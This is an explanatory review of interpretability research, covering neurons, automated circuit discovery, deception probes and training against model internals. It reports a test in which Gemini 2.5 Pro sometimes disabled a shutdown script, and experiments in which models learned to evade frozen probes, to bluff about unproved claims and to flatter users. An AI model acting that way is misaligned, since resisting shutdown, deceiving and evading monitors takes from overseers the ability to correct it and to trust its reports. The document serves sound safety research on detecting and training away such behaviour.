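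Shone and Dunlap reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) by looking at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

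*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since a researcher who can label most neurons may still be unable to explain how they work together to produce a given answer.

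The prospects for short algorithms look worse. Greenblatt had already expected a full explanation of a very large model to be enormously long. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that only a few neurons matter at a time. The LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that their figures on this came from one model, and tested 23. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A neuron count is only a rough guide to an algorithm's complexity, but the increase suggests that explaining a single token from a larger model means keeping track of many more parts.

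### Can they automate the work?

Conmy also argued that researchers can automate most of their useful techniques. He thought they had to automate them, because sciences usually take decades to mature and AI was moving much faster. He acknowledged that Olah disagreed.

Conmy had already helped automate one step. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that finds the circuit behind a behaviour. For example, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Researchers collect prompts like this one, along with similar prompts that do not favour any particular ending. They describe the model as a set of components joined by 32,000 connections. ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing each connection's normal signal with the signal from the second set of prompts.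 If this worsens the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. It left 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

People still had to choose the behaviour and the prompts, and then work out what the surviving parts did. The results also depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny test networks, ACDC did badly with one kind of replacement signal and perfectly with another. Conmy soon co-wrote *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, which reported that a different method did better than ACDC.

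By 2026 researchers had automated much of the interpretation as well. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested whether the descriptions predicted when the neurons would fire. Conmy was right that this kind of work could scale. Judgement has been harder to automate. In AuditBench, agents with good tools dismissed evidence they already had. In 2023 a commenter asked Conmy who would check the output of automated interpretability, and how findings about small, odd tasks would add up to a general theory. Conmy answered that any claim about the end product would be pure speculation.

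### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and had turned to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Conmy co-wrote both posts explaining the change. Complete reverse-engineering still looked far out of reach, but partial understanding had already proved useful, for example in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team also regretted how it had studied SAEs in 2024. It had worked on making them reproduce activations more accurately without knowing how much accuracy anyone needed, and the SAEs then did poorly on practical tasks such as removing knowledge from a model.

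The team now wanted to judge projects by their results on measurable tasks, and wanted researchers to try the simplest method first, even if it didn't involve studying the model's internals. For example, in one of the team's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's chain of thought and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. The team also set a higher bar for research on toy models and GPT-2 Small, a category that includes both the grokking study and Conmy's early work on circuits.

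Google DeepMind's published plans still cover all three of Conmy's routes. For the test route, researchers would investigate a particular bad action to find out whether the model was scheming or merely confused, which is much easier than proving a whole model safe. For the validation route, they would compare models trained with and without a safety technique to see what the technique had changed. They would also use model internals to influence training. The plans add probes that need little compute and monitor a model during use, which Conmy had not listed. None of these goals requires a complete explanation of a model, which fits his reply to the charge of understanding-based safety.

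Ngo objected to the reasoning behind the change, as he had to Segerie's. He argued that asking how each project will reduce risk, especially within ten years, draws researchers away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The team had granted that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it, but thought researchers already did too much of it because they enjoy it.

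Cammarata's essay gives Ngo some support. It draws on many months of studying neurons and circuits in image and language models, including a return to an old image-recognition model. If it holds up, it could change how the whole field works. But it took Shone and Dunlap's practical tests to show that developers can use neurons to detect when a safety method has failed.

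## Using a model's internals to train it

A developer can use the test and validation routes to find out that a model or a training method is faulty, but neither route makes a model safe. Conmy's training route would use interpretability as part of training, and he suggested two ways to do this.

The first is to reward a model when its internal reasoning matches the reasoning it writes out. If a model wrote that it had checked a million lines of code, but its activations showed that it had only imitated the style of such reports, it would lose reward. Developers would need a tool that turns activations into statements about the model's reasoning, and a way to compare those statements with the text. Any error in the tool would cause an error in the reward. A model that planned a fraud and wrote down the plan would also get the full reward, because the reward depends on whether the reasoning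 matches the text, not on whether the reasoning is good.

The second is to penalise complicated or slow computation. Training tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and the penalty adds a term to it:

total loss = task loss + λ × complexity

The task loss measures how badly the model does its job. Complexity measures how much computation the model uses, and the developer chooses a number, λ, that sets how much complexity counts. Developers would need a measure of complexity they can calculate at every training step, such as the number of active neurons or, for speed, the number of layers the model needs to reach its answer. Researchers could follow a short computation more easily, and it might leave less room for hidden reasoning.

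But the penalty could also favour deception. Suppose an honest code review and a bluff both have a task loss of 0.2, but the review has a complexity of 50 and the bluff 10. If λ is 0.01, the total loss is 0.7 for the review and 0.3 for the bluff. Conmy's account of how deception arises relies partly on such a bias towards simple solutions.

*Three ways interpretability could be impactful* ranks using a model's internals to train it last, because of competition from other training methods. Conmy's view was tentative, since few people were working on training for interpretability and he was curious to see projects. A commenter called the idea "definitely interesting" but denied that it was a way for interpretability to help with alignment. Conmy replied that rewarding the right mechanism is basically an extension of process-based feedback, one of the competing methods. He granted that it might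 be infeasible, or might work only with heavy optimisation pressure on the model's thinking, which would be worrying.

### When a detector becomes a training target

That worry has since become the main objection to using a model's internals to train it. If developers penalise a model whenever a deception probe fires, the model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by changing its activations so that the probe misses its deception. Developers can't tell from the probe alone which has happened. Critics therefore want them to keep a held-out detector, one they never use in training, to test the finished model independently.

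In the earlier example of 1,000 models, only 2.2% of the models that the detector cleared were deceptive. If developers train against the detector and its detection rate falls from 80% to 20%, it misses 76 of the 95 deceptive models and still clears 855 honest ones. Then 8.2% of the cleared models are deceptive, hardly less than the 9.5% of all models that were deceptive before the test.

But the training might also make some models honest. If it cut the number of deceptive models from 95 to about 25, the cleared models would be as safe as before, even with a detector that catches only one in five. Nobody can work out from first principles which effect is larger, so developers would have to measure both effects.

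### Competing with better data

Several methods use internals to change what a model learns without scoring it with a detector. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Nanda helped to develop, is meant for cases such as the one in which training on insecure code makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Researchers look for directions in the activations that stand for the unwanted concept. If v is such a direction, written as a vector of length 1, they replace each activation h during training with

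h − (h · v)v

During training, researchers delete the part of h that lies along v, so the model has to learn the task without that concept. They stop deleting it after training. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), this method reduced the wider misbehaviour about tenfold in two models, but researchers had to train an SAE for each model and interpret its features by hand.

Preventative steering does the reverse, adding a steering vector for flattery during training to stop a model from learning to flatter. The vector already pushes the model towards the flattering answers in the data, so training changes the weights less in that direction. Researchers remove the vector after training, before anyone uses the model.

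Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using data that taught either sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making things up). Without steering, the models showed the trait in 89–100% of cases. The strongest steering lowered sycophancy to between 28% and 76%, depending on the model, and hallucination only to between 70% and 95%. General knowledge barely changed, but safety did. In the largest model, steering against hallucination reduced the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 91% to 6%. Steering a Llama model against sycophancy raised that rate from 8% to 12%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller change could be noise.

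Both methods compete with a simpler one, inoculation prompting. It asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model links the behaviour to the request instead of adopting it in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) points out that this requires only changes to prompts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a reduction in misbehaviour from about 20% to 3% in one model, though the behaviour can remain latent. It recommends stopping training early as another option. Conmy expected this kind of competition. Google DeepMind's interpretability team likewise called "just get better data" an extremely strong baseline.

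Interpretability can also help find the bad data. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied a public dataset of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected. Before training a model on the pairs, the researchers, most of them at Goodfire, ran both answers through it with an SAE. They grouped related features, measured which groups were more active in the preferred answers, and predicted that training would strengthen these. They then trained the model and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed (an R² of 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (an R² of 0.58).

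The method showed that the dataset taught models to comply with some harmful requests, and tests after training confirmed this. It also found things nobody would have thought to test, such as a cluster of fan fiction, described by Ai2 (2026), the institute that made the dataset, in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. This part of the work fits Conmy's validation route because it helps developers predict what training will do without training the model against a detector.

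Bhalla and colleagues also tried to change what the model learned. For harmful requests, adjusting the reward by a score for the relevant concept worked best, and it worked fairly consistently on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They had less success with four narrower behaviours, such as flattering users who asked about speculative physics. Their best interventions reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented web links was statistically reliable. Suppressing one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often suppressed others too.

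Sometimes the training data contains nothing obviously bad to remove. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, another Goodfire paper, studied the open model OLMo 3. After preference training, the model gives in more often when a user falsely says its answer is wrong. Yet an AI judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training answers, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones. Filtering the data, adjusting the reward and inoculation prompting all worked about as well as training less, which also loses some of the benefits of the training.

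Fel and colleagues instead added a penalty of the same form as Conmy's, with reliance on sycophancy in place of complexity. For each training example, they measured how far the model's activations lay in the direction of sycophancy and how much moving them in that direction would change the model's preference between the two answers. The penalty was the square of the product of these two quantities, averaged over examples. It kept sycophancy close to its level before preference training while the model retained nearly all of the other gains, and it also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Some other versions of the penalty failed. Still, this is the best evidence against Conmy's ranking, because a method that used internals succeeded where the usual alternatives did not.

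### A probe on a frozen copy

Goodfire's best-known experiment uses probes as a training signal. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to make Google's Gemma 3 12B hallucinate less. Checking every claim with a stronger model and a web search is expensive, so they checked only a sample of answers this way and trained probes to predict the verdicts. When a probe flags a claim, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then score the retraction or correction, and the score becomes part of the reward.

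These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model while that copy processes text written by the model in training. The model in training can therefore change its score only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model making fewer errors, 13 from its corrections, and 35 from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer. An untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations, so much of the benefit did not depend on the training. Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the stronger model with web search.

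The probes also ranked corrections just as well when run on the trained model's activations. Prasad and colleagues concluded that learning the behaviour had been easier for the model than evading the probe, and warned that further training might change this.

### The dispute over intentional design

In February 2026, Goodfire co-founder Tom McGrath set out a much larger ambition in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He wanted to use interpretability to choose what a model learns from each piece of data. His example was training a model on maths solutions written in the voice of a pirate, which makes it better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. An SAE can split the training update into labelled parts, so a developer could try to keep the maths and remove the pirate talk. Simply deleting the pirate part fails, because the training data still reward pirate talk and the model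 learns it another way. McGrath's principle was therefore not to fight gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights.

Some people in AI safety call any use of interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique". Nanda disagreed in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, and a commenter there argued for keeping a detector out of training. Developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its chain of thought, and then the internals that produce it. If they train on the internals and the warning signs disappear, the model may only have learned to hide them, and developers have no deeper level left to check. The commenter also expected companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone had already shown that it caused such hiding.

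McGrath proposed training with one set of techniques and testing with another. Training tools must use little compute because they run at every step, so SAEs might suit that job. A test before release runs only once, so developers could use slower tools, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model. He admitted that the proposal was hypothetical and that tools relying on the same assumption about how models represent concepts might fail together. The separation therefore works only to the extent that the tools are independent, and a company that sells training methods would not be the best judge of whether they are.

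Nanda did not know whether using internals to train the most advanced models would do more good than harm, and he doubted that it would happen soon. But he saw no fundamental reason to forbid it, since developers already train on behaviour, which is also an imperfect proxy for what they want. He told the commenter that interpretability includes many techniques, so if one kind of probe breaks, another might still work. He also doubted that interpretability was yet a good enough test for developers to lose much by training on it. He thought the risk would depend on how developers use the internals. Later experiments have tested several of his guesses.

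### Whether detectors survive

Nanda distinguishes two ways to train a model on a probe's score. Developers can trace the score back through the network to compute exactly how to change the activations to lower it. Or they can add the score to the reward, which only makes some answers more likely than others. Nanda expected the second method to do less damage to probes. One commenter guessed the opposite, that a model trained by reward would learn to evade many probes at once. Fel and colleagues' results support Nanda's expectation. When they trained models not to cheat on tasks, passing gradients through the probe's score stopped the cheating but made the original probe much worse. The probe stayed largely reliable when gradients did not pass through its score.

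Nanda also distinguished frozen probes from ones that developers keep retraining. He guessed that retraining would change behaviour more effectively but produce models that no probe could read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) tested both kinds on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, backpropagating through the probe. The models quickly learned to evade frozen probes and stayed harmful. Continuously updated probes did reduce harmful answers and lying, as Nanda guessed, but contrary to his guess, a newly trained probe could still detect both about as well as before.

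The new behaviour was sometimes odd. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and called it a "bomb dish".

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with rewards from a frozen copy of the model. The resulting models were as useful as those trained with continuously updated probes but less harmful, and harmfulness was easier to detect in them. Freezing both the probe and the model it reads therefore seems safer than freezing only the probe, which is not enough if the model is changing.

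The last distinction is close to McGrath's principle. Nanda thought an intervention must be very robust if the model can do its task only by breaking the intervention, but much less robust if the intervention only makes one good solution more attractive than another. Bhalla and colleagues found some support for this. When they steered a model towards refusing harmful requests while the data taught it to comply, the steering vector lost some of its effect. The vector stayed more usable when they steered so that the model didn't need to learn the unwanted behaviour. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) adds that training with a lie detector is safest when the detector is accurate and a strong penalty keeps the model close to an honest one.

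When a probe fails after such training, the information may have moved elsewhere in the activations, disappeared from that layer, or remained in a form that a simple probe cannot detect. Fel and colleagues therefore try, in order, the original probe, a new one of the same kind, a more complex one, one at another layer, and a separate model. In most of their experiments, a new probe of the same kind was enough.

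Keeping a detector out of training helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will keep working. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on logic puzzles and rewarded it for claims it had not proved. The model learned to bluff, but it was never trained against a probe fitted beforehand, which could still read the truth from its activations and would have exposed the bluff. But *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during ordinary training on a coding reward, while the score of a probe refitted along the way fell only to 0.792. Held-out detectors may therefore need refitting too.

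Refitting requires examples correctly labelled as honest or deceptive. Researchers had these labels in these experiments because they chose the behaviour in advance and could recognise it in the answers. A developer whose model bluffs about a million lines of code would not know which answers to label as bluffs.
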